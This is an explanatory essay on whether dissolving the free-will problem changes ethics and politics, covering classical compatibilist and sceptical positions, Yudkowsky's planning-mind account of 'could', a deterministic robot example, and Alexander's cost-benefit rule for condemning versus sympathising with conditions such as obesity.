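# Does dissolving the free-will problem change ethics and politics?

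## The free-will problem and what it means to deflate it

Free will, as philosophers debate it, is the control over one's choices that a person seems to need before anyone can fairly blame or praise them. Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years over whether people have it. Deflationary accounts of free will hold that the question is confused, or much shallower than it looks, and that one can explain it away or answer it with an ordinary notion of choice. Even if such an account is right, it is unclear whether anything should change in how people blame each other, how courts punish, or how a state distributes money and care.

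A shop assistant steals £200 from the till, and the owner finds out. The assistant knew the money was not his, and nobody had threatened him. The owner is angry and thinks the anger is fair. Then the assistant's sister tells the owner about his gambling debts, a father who also stole, and the impulsiveness he has shown since he was four. Each of these had causes, and those causes had causes, going back to before he was born. If that chain led to the theft, the owner may start to wonder in what sense the assistant could have left the money alone, and whether he deserves to be punished.

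### The standard positions

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix one possible future. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen stated the worry about determinism compactly in his Consequence Argument, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). The argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before our birth is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So our acts, which follow from them, are not up to us either.

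Compatibilism is the view that free will, in the sense that matters, can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists have to find a fault in van Inwagen's argument, and David Lewis proposed one. Lewis agreed that nobody can do anything that breaks a law of nature, but he argued that a person may still be able to do something such that, if they did it, some law would have been broken. Philosophers still dispute whether that weaker ability is enough for freedom.

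Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that people have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. Free-will sceptics hold that people lack the control they would need to deserve blame or praise simply for what they did. Older sceptics were mostly hard determinists, who thought that determinism is true and rules out free will. That position has few defenders now, largely because of quantum mechanics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). One of its successors is hard incompatibilism, the view that people lack the control needed to deserve blame or praise in this way, whether or not determinism is true.

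Sceptics about free will can accept that determinism is false and still keep their position. Ayer (1954), in *Freedom and Necessity*, put the difficulty as a dilemma. If it is an accident that a man chooses as he does, holding him responsible for the choice looks irrational. If it is not an accident, his choice presumably has a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. Tracing the choice to his character only moves the dilemma back a step, since one can ask how he came to have that character.

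If the moment at the till were rerun many times, with the assistant's debts, beliefs, temper and passing thoughts exactly the same and nothing fixing the outcome, he would take the money in some runs and shut the drawer in others. No fact about him would account for the difference. Sceptics call this the luck objection. Some libertarians reply that the agent himself, rather than any event inside him, causes the choice. Hard incompatibilists grant that this could in theory supply the missing control, but they doubt that it fits with physics. Other libertarians deny that a choice must be either determined or a matter of chance. Karl Popper thought it absurd to say that nothing lies between the two, as Bonicalzi (2024) reports in *Free Will*, and more recent writers appeal to causes that make a choice probable without guaranteeing it. Libertarians still need to explain where control comes from,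 because removing a cause does not by itself give a person control over what happens next.

### What "responsible" can mean

A lot of confusion comes from the word "responsible", which covers several different relations between the assistant and the missing money. Caruso and Pereboom separate these relations in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*.

He caused the loss. That is causal responsibility, and a fallen branch can have it too.

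The theft may also show something about him, perhaps that he cares little about other people's property. Philosophers call this attributability. Attributing a quality to someone requires no judgement about what he deserves, and this applies to good qualities as well. Albert Einstein, who did not believe in free will, told an interviewer in 1929, "I claim credit for nothing". One can agree that he deserves no credit and still call him an exceptionally original thinker.

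The assistant is also answerable for what he did. The owner can ask him why he did it and whether he thought it was right, and if his reasons are bad, can ask him to apologize or change his ways. These requests make sense because the assistant, unlike the branch, can weigh reasons.

Accountability is the disputed sense of responsibility. Holding the assistant accountable means treating him as a proper target of resentment, indignation or punishment, and people usually suppose that he is one because he deserves it. Caruso and Pereboom, both sceptics, accept the other senses of responsibility but reject accountability when it rests on basic desert.

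Basic desert means deserving blame, praise, punishment or reward just because of what one knowingly did, whatever good or harm the response does. In an imagined afterlife with an all-knowing judge, punishment can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If a thief should still be treated somewhat worse there than an honest man, only basic desert could be the reason. Basic desert is usually understood as a reason to blame that other reasons can outweigh, so the thief's victim might have better reasons to forgive.

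A forward-looking justification defends blame or punishment by its effects, such as protecting other shopkeepers, deterring other assistants, reforming this one, or repairing his relationship with the owner. Some philosophers combine this kind of justification with talk of desert. Caruso and Pereboom ascribe to Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas the view that a judge may properly say the thief deserves his sentence, while the practice of saying such things is justified by its good results. On this view the thief does deserve his sentence by the standards of the practice, but his desert is not basic.

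Some of what the owner wants doesn't depend on whether the assistant acted freely. A civil court can order him to pay back the £200 because he caused the loss and the owner has a right to the money.

### Four kinds of deflation

The oldest kind of deflation treats the problem as a confusion of language. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Water running down a channel has liberty because nothing blocks it, even though it runs down of necessity. "Free will" therefore refers to a man's freedom to do what he has the will to do without being stopped, not to a freedom of the will itself. Hobbes accepted that he could do a thing if he willed it, but he considered it "an absurd speech" to say that he could will if he willed. Russell uses that line as the epigraph to his chapter *The Free Will Problem*.

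Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, called the whole dispute "merely verbal". He took necessity to be only the regular conjunction of like events and our habit of inferring one from the other. Everyone relies on such regularity in people. A prisoner planning his escape, for example, sees that the gaoler will not bend and works on the stone and iron instead. Liberty, for Hume, is the power to act or not act as one wills, and everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has it. Hume then argued that blame requires causes. If a theft came from nothing lasting in the thief's character, it would count against him no more than a sneeze would.

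Moritz Schlick, a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers hostile to metaphysics, thought Hume had settled the free-will problem and that the continuing discussion was a scandal. As Bonicalzi sets out, Schlick traced the confusion to two uses of the word "law". Laws of the state tell people what to do and threaten those who don't want to do it, whereas laws of nature only describe what happens. Celestial mechanics doesn't give the planets orders, and psychological laws don't give people orders either; they describe how people come to want things and act on what they want. Someone who confuses the two uses will take "this law has no exceptions" to mean "this law forces you". Schlick concluded that the opposite of freedom is compulsion, not causation. A man is unfree when he is behind a locked door, or when someone with a gun makes him do "what otherwise he would not do",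 a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

Ayer contrasted a kleptomaniac with an ordinary thief. The kleptomaniac will steal even if he resolves not to. The thief's decision has causes, but it makes a difference, because he would have left the money if he had resolved to. So only a special sort of cause removes freedom. For Ayer, to say that the shop assistant could have acted otherwise is to say that he would have done so if he had chosen to, that his act was voluntary in a way the kleptomaniac's is not, and that nobody compelled him to choose as he did. The assistant seems to meet all three conditions.

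This account explains well why people excuse the kleptomaniac and the man with a gun at his head, but it is less convincing as a way of dissolving the whole problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will describes Luke, an agoraphobic whose fear is so strong that he cannot even choose to go outside. It may well be true that he would go outside if he chose to, yet he is plainly unable to go. Ayer's contrast between the ordinary thief and the kleptomaniac does not obviously explain why Luke is unfree, because Luke would act on a decision to go out if he could make one. If we can ask whether Luke could have chosen differently, it is hard to see why we cannot ask the same about the thief.

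Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, a libertarian's reply to Schlick, denied that people see a free-will problem because they confuse two kinds of law. They think blame requires a break in the chain of causes because they think it requires that the person could have acted otherwise, and distinguishing the two kinds of law does not address that belief. Campbell also attacked Schlick's alternative, on which asking who is responsible amounts to asking whom one should punish or reward to influence conduct. A dog that runs off with its master's chops can learn from punishment, but nobody holds it morally responsible. People also make allowances for a thief with a terrible upbringing, though he may be as teachable as anyone else. Campbell's further complaint, that Schlick could not hold the dead responsible for anything, is weaker, since Schlick could say that the dead were once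 open to influence. The dog example is harder to answer, and it suggests that people mean more by blame than that someone was free from compulsion and able to learn from punishment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, offers a different kind of deflation, based on how minds plan. He holds that the sense of free will comes from a mind's need to treat several actions as open while it works out which one to take. On this view, most of the work of dissolving the question is explaining why it feels so deep. Hume roughly anticipated this idea in a note, where he attributed the belief in an uncaused will partly to "a false sensation or seeming experience" of liberty while acting.

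P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* starts from human practice instead. It argues that holding people responsible is part of living among them and needs no metaphysical support. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, guilt, indignation and the like "reactive attitudes", and most philosophers now agree with him at least that blame consists largely of such attitudes. Hume arguably belongs to this camp too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* contrasts the "classical" reading, on which Hume analyses concepts, with a "naturalistic" one that gives the main role to moral feeling.

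Dennett deflates the problem by asking what people want free will for. If foresight, self-control and the capacity to respond to reasons give them every kind of control worth wanting, they lose nothing by lacking some further metaphysical power. Dennett also thinks the fear of being a prisoner of causes is misplaced. He wrote that "a jail without a jailer is not a jail", and causes are not an agent holding people captive.

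### Deflating free will and denying it

These philosophers do not deny free will, but they agree with the deniers about a good deal. Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, describes a man deciding between schnitzel and spaghetti for lunch. Compatibilists and deniers agree that he has a choice, and that he would eat the spaghetti if he preferred it. They can also agree that, with him and the world exactly as they were, he was going to choose schnitzel. They disagree about whether the control he has is the control that matters for responsibility. Deniers think responsibility requires much more control, and some think it requires ultimate control, which means being the final source of one's action, including of the character that produced it.

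A deflationist therefore thinks that no deep question is left, or that ordinary choice answers it. A sceptic thinks the question is a good one and the answer is no. Yet a sceptic may well agree with Hobbes that the idea of willing one's own will is absurd, and add that people have been punishing one another on the basis of that idea for centuries. Ayer's analysis explains the sense in which the shop assistant acted freely, but it does not settle whether someone who was free in that sense deserves to suffer for what they did, apart from any good the suffering does.

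### What "practical consequences" could mean

Smilansky treats it as a question in its own right what people should do if they turn out to have no substantial free will, or a much weaker kind than they thought, and regards it as partly ethical and partly empirical. The same mixture turns up when one asks what follows from deflation. At least four different things could change:

- What is justified. The owner or the judge might lose a reason they thought they had. A court could hand down the same six months as before and simply need another defence of it.
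- Policy, such as sentencing rules, prison conditions, or whether a health service charges people for illnesses linked to their habits.
- People's feelings and conduct. Whether someone who comes to accept a deflationary account resents thieves less, or steals more, is a matter for psychologists.
- How ethical inquiry proceeds. People who stop arguing about free will might ask better questions about values and blame. They might also ask the old ones in new words.

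Hume and Schlick already disagree about this list. Hume thought nothing could be "more innocent" than the doctrine of necessity, and doubted that any philosophical theory could alter the moral sentiments. A man who has been robbed of a large sum does not get over his vexation by reflecting on the order of the universe, and Hume saw no reason why he should give up his resentment either. Schlick started from nearly the same analysis of freedom, but wanted civilised societies to stop defending punishment as retaliation and to use it only to shape people's motives. That would change what is justified, and probably policy too. Both positions are compatible with the claim that freedom is the opposite of compulsion, so Schlick needed a separate argument about what punishment is for.

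## How a planning mind produces the sense of free will

Hume discussed the feeling of liberty only in a note, but Yudkowsky made it the main thing to explain in a 2008 series of blog posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The series is probably the most detailed attempt to dissolve the free-will question. LessWrong Wiki's *Free will (solution)* calls free will "about as easy as a philosophical problem in reductionism can get" and asks readers to try it themselves before they look at the answer.

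### What would count as a dissolution

*Dissolving the Question* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can argue about this while expecting the same observations. Pointing that out shows that the argument is empty, but it doesn't explain why they thought it was worth having. Yudkowsky thinks philosophers stop too early with free will in the same way. They argue that we have it or that we don't, sometimes after carefully defining the term, or they prove that the concept contradicts itself. None of this explains why people still feel that they have free will.

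So he sets the exercise of writing a "stack trace" of the free-will debate. In programming, a stack trace shows the chain of function calls that led to the point where a program failed. Here it would list the mental steps that make the question seem real, each simple enough not to be puzzling itself. The trace has to explain how a brain produces the illusion of free will. An evolutionary explanation, such as that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will might have been more cheerful and left more children, would only give a reason for the illusion to exist.

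By this standard, Ayer left the job unfinished, because he defined "could have acted otherwise" but didn't explain why people who understand his definition still worry. Yudkowsky also proposes a test: if any dissatisfaction lingers, the question remains. He admits that a lack of dissatisfaction doesn't show the question is gone, since people can feel finished when they are not. The trace is a better test because other people can check its steps.

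### Reachable states

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky begins his own explanation with three apples on a table. Anyone can count the apples, but it is hard to say how a table that "could" have held four would differ from one that could not. He concludes that this kind of possibility is part of someone's picture of the world, and he looks for it in how early artificial-intelligence programs made plans.

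A simple planner has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another. One method, forward chaining, builds a list of the states that can be reached from the start and labels each one "reachable". If the actions include driving from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, a planner that starts in San Jose adds both cities to the list. Once the goal is on the list, the planner has a plan. The label passes from actions to their results, so someone who can throw a rock can break a window. The basic actions are labeled reachable from the outset, because otherwise the planner would have nothing to search.

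Yudkowsky proposes that human brains contain an instinctive planner of roughly this sort, and that its "reachable" label feels like "I could do that". Planners also need a label for states they have ruled out, such as owning a perpetual motion machine. When people hear that physics allows only one future, they take it to mean that every action except one is ruled out in the same way, which clashes with the feeling that several actions are open. Yudkowsky thinks both labels are just how the planner keeps track of its options, and that people mistake them for features of the world. They make the same mistake when they think a coin that has already landed is in itself fifty per cent heads.

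### A robot with three options

Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who credits Yudkowsky's posts with changing his mind, describes a robot called Willy that can greet its experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. Willy likes greetings, bunny smiles and the noise of smashing, and a pseudorandom number generator sets how much it likes each one from day to day. The generator's output looks random but is always the same for a given starting seed, so Willy is fully deterministic. On the first day, the weights for how much Willy likes each are 0.8 for a greeting, 0.5 for a smile and 0.2 for smashing noise. Willy scores each action by predicting what it would bring, multiplying those predictions by the weights and adding up the results.

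| Action | Greetings (× 0.8) | Bunny smiles (× 0.5) | Smashing noise (× 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet the experimenter | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Feed the bunny | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Break the jar | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

Greeting has the highest total, so Willy greets the experimenter.

If someone pauses the program after the first row, the memory holds one total, 0.95, and two rows still to fill in. The code and the seed allow only one outcome, but nothing in the machine yet records that it will be a greeting. If Willy could describe its own state accurately, it would report that it can greet, feed or smash and does not know which it will do. "Can" here means that the action is on the list and that Willy would perform it if that action's total came out highest. This is true of all three actions, even though two of them will never happen.

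Although Willy was always going to greet the experimenter, the program still has to work out the results of breaking the jar. Willy greets the experimenter because 0.95 is more than 0.60 and 0.45, and the program can only compare these numbers by calculating what would follow from actions it will not take. A programmer who knew the answer could write a shorter program that just greets, but it would still greet people on the second day, when the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and Willy breaks the jar.

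This idea is older than Yudkowsky's posts. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, wrote it as a rule for choosing between two actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s:

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), and otherwise a2.

Result(a1, s) is the situation the actor expects if it does action a1 in situation s. The theory of results branches because it gives an outcome for each action without determining which action will occur. The rule for choosing then selects the action. A deterministic process can therefore use a branching picture of the future to choose what to do, and McCarthy traced the sensation of free will to that picture and the actor's ability to inspect it.

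Free will in McCarthy's sense depends little on behaviour. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has it, while one that looks up every position in a table does not, even though the two could play identical moves. He thought a frog snapping at a fly also lacks it, as does much human action that practice has made automatic. If the shop assistant had stolen so often that his hand went to the till without his weighing any options, McCarthy's theory would count that theft as unfree, but most owners would still blame him. McCarthy said that praise and blame need more structure than his theory contains.

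### "If I wanted"

Yudkowsky recommends adding "if I wanted" to every "I could". A man at the top of a cliff could jump if he wanted to. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump because, given his brain, he will never want to. Yudkowsky points out that both statements can be true.

This is close to Ayer's analysis, and Luke, the agoraphobic, raises the same problem for it. He could go out in the same sense that the man could jump, yet he seems to lack a freedom that the man has. McCarthy offers part of an answer. People often rule out actions with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest, which is why they say things like "I could do that, but I really can't". Perhaps Luke rules out going outside in this way. But an honest assistant may rule out stealing in the same way, and nobody thinks his honesty has made him less free. Reachability explains why several options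 feel open, but it wasn't designed to distinguish excuses from ordinary motives and doesn't do so well.

### Not knowing one's own decision

Willy cannot know its choice early, but an outsider with a faster computer and a copy of Willy's code could predict that choice while Willy was still on the first row.

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that decision-makers cannot in general predict their own decisions, even if they are deterministic. The proof uses a trick from the theory of computation. If a machine always foresaw its own answer, it could not carry out the task of doing the opposite of what it foresaw. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's further conclusion that any general method for working out a decision-maker's decision must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. We can still predict particular people, such as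 a colleague who has the same lunch every day.

Lloyd believes that people feel they have free will because they can't predict their own decisions. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum instead trace the feeling to recognizing that there are choices and that picking one will take more thought. Their explanation seems better. Yudkowsky points out that people use "could" in two different senses, for a heart attack that could strike at any moment and for something they could do at will. The heart attack is unpredictable, but that doesn't make anybody feel free. Yudkowsky's own account requires both a list of reachable actions and ignorance of which one the person will choose.

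Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics and conclude that nothing has it. Yudkowsky is willing to say that he has free will, suitably defined. Their accounts of how a mind chooses are nearly the same, which supports Yudkowsky's view that whether we say free will exists matters less than how the mind makes choices.

### Many causes and no extra chooser

A planner's labels explain why several actions feel open. People also feel that if physics or upbringing settled a choice, they did not make it. In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky attributes this feeling to a mental diagram in which "Me" and "Physics" are separate arrows competing to determine the future. He thinks the diagram is wrong because a person is part of physics. People don't ask whether a hand or its fingers and thumb picked up a cup, but they do ask whether they or their neurons made a decision, because they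 cannot picture neurons adding up to a person. Yudkowsky also says that control requires a lawful world, or at least lawful patches of one, since a plan could not produce its result amid chaos.

*The Ultimate Source* addresses the demand that a free person be the final origin of their choice. Yudkowsky's example is someone who runs into a burning orphanage to save a child, and whose parents taught that people should help each other. One can ask whether the parents really made that decision, and whether the shop assistant's thieving father really made his son's.

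Yudkowsky replies that events do not have a single true cause. The Kennedy assassination depended even on the absence of any large asteroid landing on Lee Harvey Oswald beforehand, since that would have prevented it. "His upbringing caused the theft" and "his decision caused the theft" can both be true. This seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea that the more the thief's father contributed to the theft, the less the thief did himself.

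He also uses an idea from causal modelling called screening off. One thing screens off another when, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the outcome. For the theft this would be

P(theft | state of his brain and the shop now, his upbringing) = P(theft | state of his brain and the shop now).

If the assistant's father had been honest but the assistant had come to the same till with the same brain, he would still have taken the money. With the same upbringing but a different brain, he might not have. In a deterministic world, a complete description of the remote past would also settle the theft, so the probabilities alone give no reason to favour the present. Yudkowsky favours it because any calculation from the remote past to the theft has to go through the assistant's brain. Kip Werking, who had written a paper on free will, objected in the comments that one can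 still trace the chain back, as with billiard balls. He was right that screening off does not cut the chain. It does show that the past works only through the assistant, which answers the fear that his deliberation makes no difference, though the assistant still had no say in what sort of brain he would bring to the till.

People also feel that they are something over and above their motives. The rescuer might reason that they would have stayed out of the orphanage if they had needed to stop a nuclear war from the building next door, so empathy did not force them in, and they must have made an extra choice to let empathy win. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses each factor with all of them together. Willy's weights and predictions together determine what it does on the first day, and no further part of Willy picks. Its liking for greetings is not enough to determine the action, because if the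 weight on smashing had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, breaking the jar would have scored 1.05 and won. Blum and Blum add a reason why people might miss this. In their model, many processors compete to put one item at a time before the whole system, and the system is conscious only of the winners. It is unaware of so much of the processing that a decision can seem to come from nowhere.

Someone might still want to have created their whole self. Yudkowsky imagines having as much control over oneself as a novelist has over a character, including the character's temper and childhood. Even that would not be enough, since the novelist's own wishes came from somewhere. One would have to write one's entire existence before living any of it. Even if Jane could travel back in time, build herself out of atoms and supervise her own childhood, the Jane who did this would already be a product of that childhood.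 Nor would Jane be the reason that this loop existed rather than another. The philosopher Galen Strawson bases his case against ultimate responsibility on a similar impossibility.

Many philosophers conclude either that nobody has free will or that free will does not require being one's own author. Yudkowsky instead asks why anyone took the feeling of freedom as evidence of self-authorship. He thinks we should find out when the feeling occurs and take it to mean that those conditions hold. By his account, people feel free when they believe they could carry out any of several actions without interference, don't yet know which they will take, and are judging the consequences by their own emotions and morals. The feeling is usually accurate, but it can be wrong, for instance if someone has locked the door without their knowledge. It is absent when a decision is so lopsided that the choice was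 never in doubt.

### Where the options come from

Tomasik listed Willy's three possible actions for him, but the assistant had to think of his own. He may have thought only of taking the money or facing his creditors, and never of asking for an advance on his wages. The dissolution explains why the options he considers feel open, but a critic can fairly complain that it doesn't explain how he came to consider those options. Defenders can reply that this is an enormous problem for cognitive science, but a different one. The puzzle was how anyone can decide anything in a deterministic world, and the example of a chess program, which gets its options from the rules, is enough to solve it.

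The reply works against the metaphysical worry, since it is hard to see how any account of where options come from would bring back a conflict with determinism. It works less well by Yudkowsky's own standard, which was to explain every step. It also leaves out something that matters for blame, because people judge a thief differently if the decent option never occurred to him. The posts also offer little explanation of why a search process should feel like anything at all. McCarthy avoided that question by separating the mechanism from awareness of it, so that a chess program can have the mechanism without the awareness.

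### Whether anyone doubted this kind of control

Werking made a more damaging complaint. He said nobody ever doubted that people weigh options and act on the result, and that people instead fear that circumstances outside their control settled their whole lives before they were born. If an alien created you five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple, and you picked it up, you would have the local control that Yudkowsky describes, but Werking thought hardly anyone would call it free will.

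Yudkowsky answered that the alien is frightening because it is another agent that may have further plans for you, whereas physics has no plans. He also objected to the word "before". A person's future comes after their decisions and because of them, and if the laws of physics run equally well in both directions, one might as well say that the past was settled fifty years later. Werking replied that the disturbing part was that the future is fixed, and that he had not meant it became fixed at some early date. Werking had the better argument here, because removing the alien's plans or the word "before" doesn't give anyone a say in what they started with.

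Werking was probably wrong that nobody is confused about local control. Tomasik argued in a 2007 essay that people should assume they have libertarian free will, because without it they would have no real control over what they did, including what they believed. The following year he tried to fit Yudkowsky's arguments into this view and found that the view made no sense. Tomasik is only one example, and Werking admitted that he had no data on what most people mean by free will either.

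Yudkowsky told Werking that he chiefly wanted to save the sensation of freedom. Moral responsibility, he said, was a question of morality and would need "a whole different class of arguments". So clearing up the confusion about free will may affect ethics, but it does not settle who deserves what. If the alien had made a thief, given him debts and put him at a till, the thief could feel that his options were open, compare them and take the £200. Yudkowsky's account would fit him as well as it fits the shop assistant, and would leave open whether either of them deserved punishment.

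## The case that dissolving the problem improves moral and political thinking

Yudkowsky separated the feeling of freedom from the question of who deserves what, but he expected that explaining the feeling would help with ethics. He hoped, in part, that someone who has explained "could" as a label in a planning mind might explain "should" in the same way, and then argue about values with less confusion. Other writers claim, more boldly, that many moral and political disputes depend on whether somebody was "really" to blame, and that these disputes get easier once people ask instead what blaming would achieve.

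### From "could" to "should"

Yudkowsky discussed "could" before morality because he thought it was an easier case of the same mistake, which is treating a mental label as a feature of the world. He also wanted readers to give up the idea of a chooser outside the causal order first, since any mind that works out what is right must do so by some lawful process. His eventual aim was to build an artificial intelligence that does what is right, and a programmer can't achieve that by declaring the answer self-evident.

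Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, imagines a train bearing down on a child. A switch would stop the train, a string would flip the switch, and a button would pull the string. A planner works forwards from the button to the switch, labelling each step "reachable". It also applies the label "should" by working backwards from the outcome. If the child should live, someone should flip the switch, and so should pull the string and press the button. The planner has a plan when the two labels meet.

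In a machine built only to save children, "should" would mean "leads to the child living". In a human being, it stands for a list of considerations too long to write out in full, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and all the arguments that would change the person's mind. Yudkowsky thinks moral claims can still be true, and he compares them to claims about remainders. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A creature that saw this at a glance might mistake the remainder for a physical property like electric charge, but it would still be right that the remainder is 2. Similarly, a pill that made someone want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" refers to that list of considerations, not to whatever the person wants.

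By Yudkowsky's own account, the practical gain is modest: "You go on with the same morals as before". People who feared that a universe of mere physics has no meaning can stop worrying. Those who had argued themselves out of caring for others, perhaps because it doesn't spread their genes, can start caring again. Everyone else can return to the moral arguments they were having, which Yudkowsky says the theory can't settle, at least until somebody builds the machine he has in mind.

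He also admits that "should" is not quite like "could". Explaining why our options feel open ends the puzzle about "could", but after explaining how people judge what they should do, we can still ask whether they ought to judge that way. He thinks we can only answer with the moral sense we already have. This matters for punishment because one of the questions on Yudkowsky's own list is whether justice has been served. If the shop owner thinks justice includes the thief getting what he deserves, "should" will spread backwards from the thief's suffering to the punishment, just as it spreads from the child's survival to the button. The method explains how the owner reasons but gives him no reason to take desert off his list.

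Gary Drescher, an artificial-intelligence researcher, had tried to go further in *Good and Real* (2006). He contrasts a machine that reacts to each situation by a fixed rule with a "choice machine", which works out what would happen if it took each action and chooses on that basis. Like Tomasik's robot, a choice machine can be fully deterministic. Drescher argues that a rational chooser should consider some things that would be true if it acted in a certain way, even if the action would not cause them. His main example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, but Drescher recommends taking only that box because, if you did,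 the million would be there.

Drescher thinks the same reasoning gives people grounds to cooperate with others who reason as they do, and he builds from this towards something like the Golden Rule. That would be a real moral conclusion, but it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. Many philosophers accept a mechanical account of choosing and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The argument is strongest for two people who reason almost identically and weakens as their reasoning diverges, so extending it to people in general looks weak in cases of ordinary temptation. The shop assistant had little reason to think that if he left the £200 alone, strangers would leave his money alone.

 

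Drescher's argument is strongest for two people who reason almost identically, and it weakens as their ways of thinking diverge.

### Is obesity a disease?

The clearest statement of the bolder claim is Scott Alexander's LessWrong post about illness, *Diseased thinking* (2010). Alexander describes a very obese woman called Sandy who asks for advice. Her husband tells her to stop eating like a pig and go to the gym. Her doctor says obesity is mostly genetic and recommends a diet pill and a consultation about surgery. Her sister calls obesity a valid way to live. Alexander concentrates on the husband and the doctor, who seem to disagree about whether obesity is a real disease.

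He says people expect a disease to have a biological cause, to be unaffected by willpower, and to be treated by doctors with things like drugs. They also expect it to be rare, unpleasant and sharply separate from normal health. Cancer meets all these expectations. Obesity arguably has a biological cause, is unpleasant and gets medical treatment, but it is hard to argue that it meets the others. Someone who knows all these facts has nothing left to discover about whether obesity is "really" a disease, just as there is nothing left to discover about whether Pluto is really a planet.

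People keep arguing because they use the word to decide two other things: whether Sandy should get sympathy or blame, and whether it is acceptable for her to seek medical treatment. Alexander had met doctors who were uneasy about suggesting stomach surgery even to patients who needed it, because they thought it was wrong to treat a problem of character with medicine.

He traces this to a picture of the will as something separate from biology. If a brain tumour causes a peaceful man to go on a killing spree, and he becomes peaceful again after surgeons remove it, many people will excuse him because the cause was biological. By the same reasoning, they need to know whether Sandy's eating comes from her body or her will. Alexander replies that everything about a person is biological, including taste in music, so this test can't separate the guilty from the sick. Conditions do differ in how far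 praise, criticism and reflection can change them. Shouting at a cancer patient won't shrink the tumour, but telling a lazy person to get up and work might cure the laziness.

He therefore argues that people should condemn a condition if doing so would reduce it enough, compared with sympathising, to be worth the hurt feelings. Otherwise they should sympathise.

The rule also turns part of a political argument into a factual question. Alexander opens with the columnist George Will's complaint that blaming crime on social or biological causes "absolves the individual of responsibility" and takes away his dignity. Under Alexander's rule, someone could believe that crime is entirely caused and still favour harsh condemnation, if it worked. Conservatives and liberals could then investigate whether it works, though they might still weigh the hurt it causes differently. Sandy's sister would also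 object that the rule assumes obesity is something to reduce.

Alexander wants people to have any treatment that works, and he rejects the worry that easy cures stop them learning personal responsibility. If that lesson mattered more than being free of heroin, he says, we should addict schoolchildren so that they could learn it by quitting. That doesn't follow, because someone might think the lesson justifies a harder cure for people who are already addicted without thinking it justifies addicting anyone. A reader made a better objection, which Alexander accepted, that the existence of a drug might discourage people from trying safer methods.

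### Schlick and Smart on blame as influence

Schlick's view of punishment as a way to shape people's motives was an early version of this idea. Campbell reports that Schlick used it to set aside remote causes. A great-grandparent may have passed on vicious tendencies, but nobody can measure that contribution, and the great-grandparent is usually out of reach. So a shop assistant who empties the till is still responsible, even if the assistant's father was a thief. If a gunman had forced the assistant to do it, punishment would need to change the gunman's motives instead. According to Bonicalzi, Schlick explained the excuse of mental illness similarly, since he thought people hesitate to punish the mentally ill because threats and promises would not alter what they do.

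*Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) quotes the theory's best-known example, which the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave in 1961. Two boys neglect their homework, one because he is lazy and the other because he is stupid. Threats and rewards can get the lazy boy to work, but nothing the schoolmaster says will help the stupid boy do better. Smart concluded that holding the lazy boy responsible has a practical justification even if his environment fully determines whether he works. He also wanted people to give up any feelings that depend on a belief in libertarian free will. Alexander's rule is close to Smart's view, but it explicitly weighs the downsides of blame.

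### Working the rule

Suppose condemnation costs each person who receives it *c* units of wellbeing, a share *p* of them change because of it, and each person who changes gains *g*. If nobody else is affected, condemnation is worthwhile when

p × g > c.

In an invented example, condemning 1,000 people does 2 units of harm to each person and 30 units of good for each one who changes. The total harm is 2,000 units. If 5% change, the good is 50 × 30 = 1,500 units, so it is better to sympathise, but if 10% change, it is 3,000 units, so it is better to condemn. The harm and good are equal when 2/30 of the people change, or about 6.7%.

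Only changes that condemnation causes should count. If 4% would have changed after friendly advice, then a 10% success rate is an improvement of only 6 points, worth 1,800 units, and sympathy is again the better response. Effects on other people can favor condemnation. In the 5% case, condemnation falls 500 units short, but it would make up the difference if seeing it kept 17 other people from becoming obese. Sandy's husband is unlikely to know any of these figures, and small errors in them would reverse the answer.

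### Whether condemning obesity reduces it

Alexander gives no figures for how often condemnation leads people to lose weight, and says this may depend on the obese person, on who condemns them and on what other treatments are available. Condemnation could also make things worse. A reader of his post pointed out that if someone isn't working because they already feel worthless, calling them worthless is unlikely to help. If shame likewise makes some people eat more, *p* has to be a net figure. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 people lost weight and another 5% became worse off by the same amount. The net figure would be 5%, and the rule would favour sympathy. If more people got worse than got better, condemnation would do more harm than good even if it hurt nobody's feelings.

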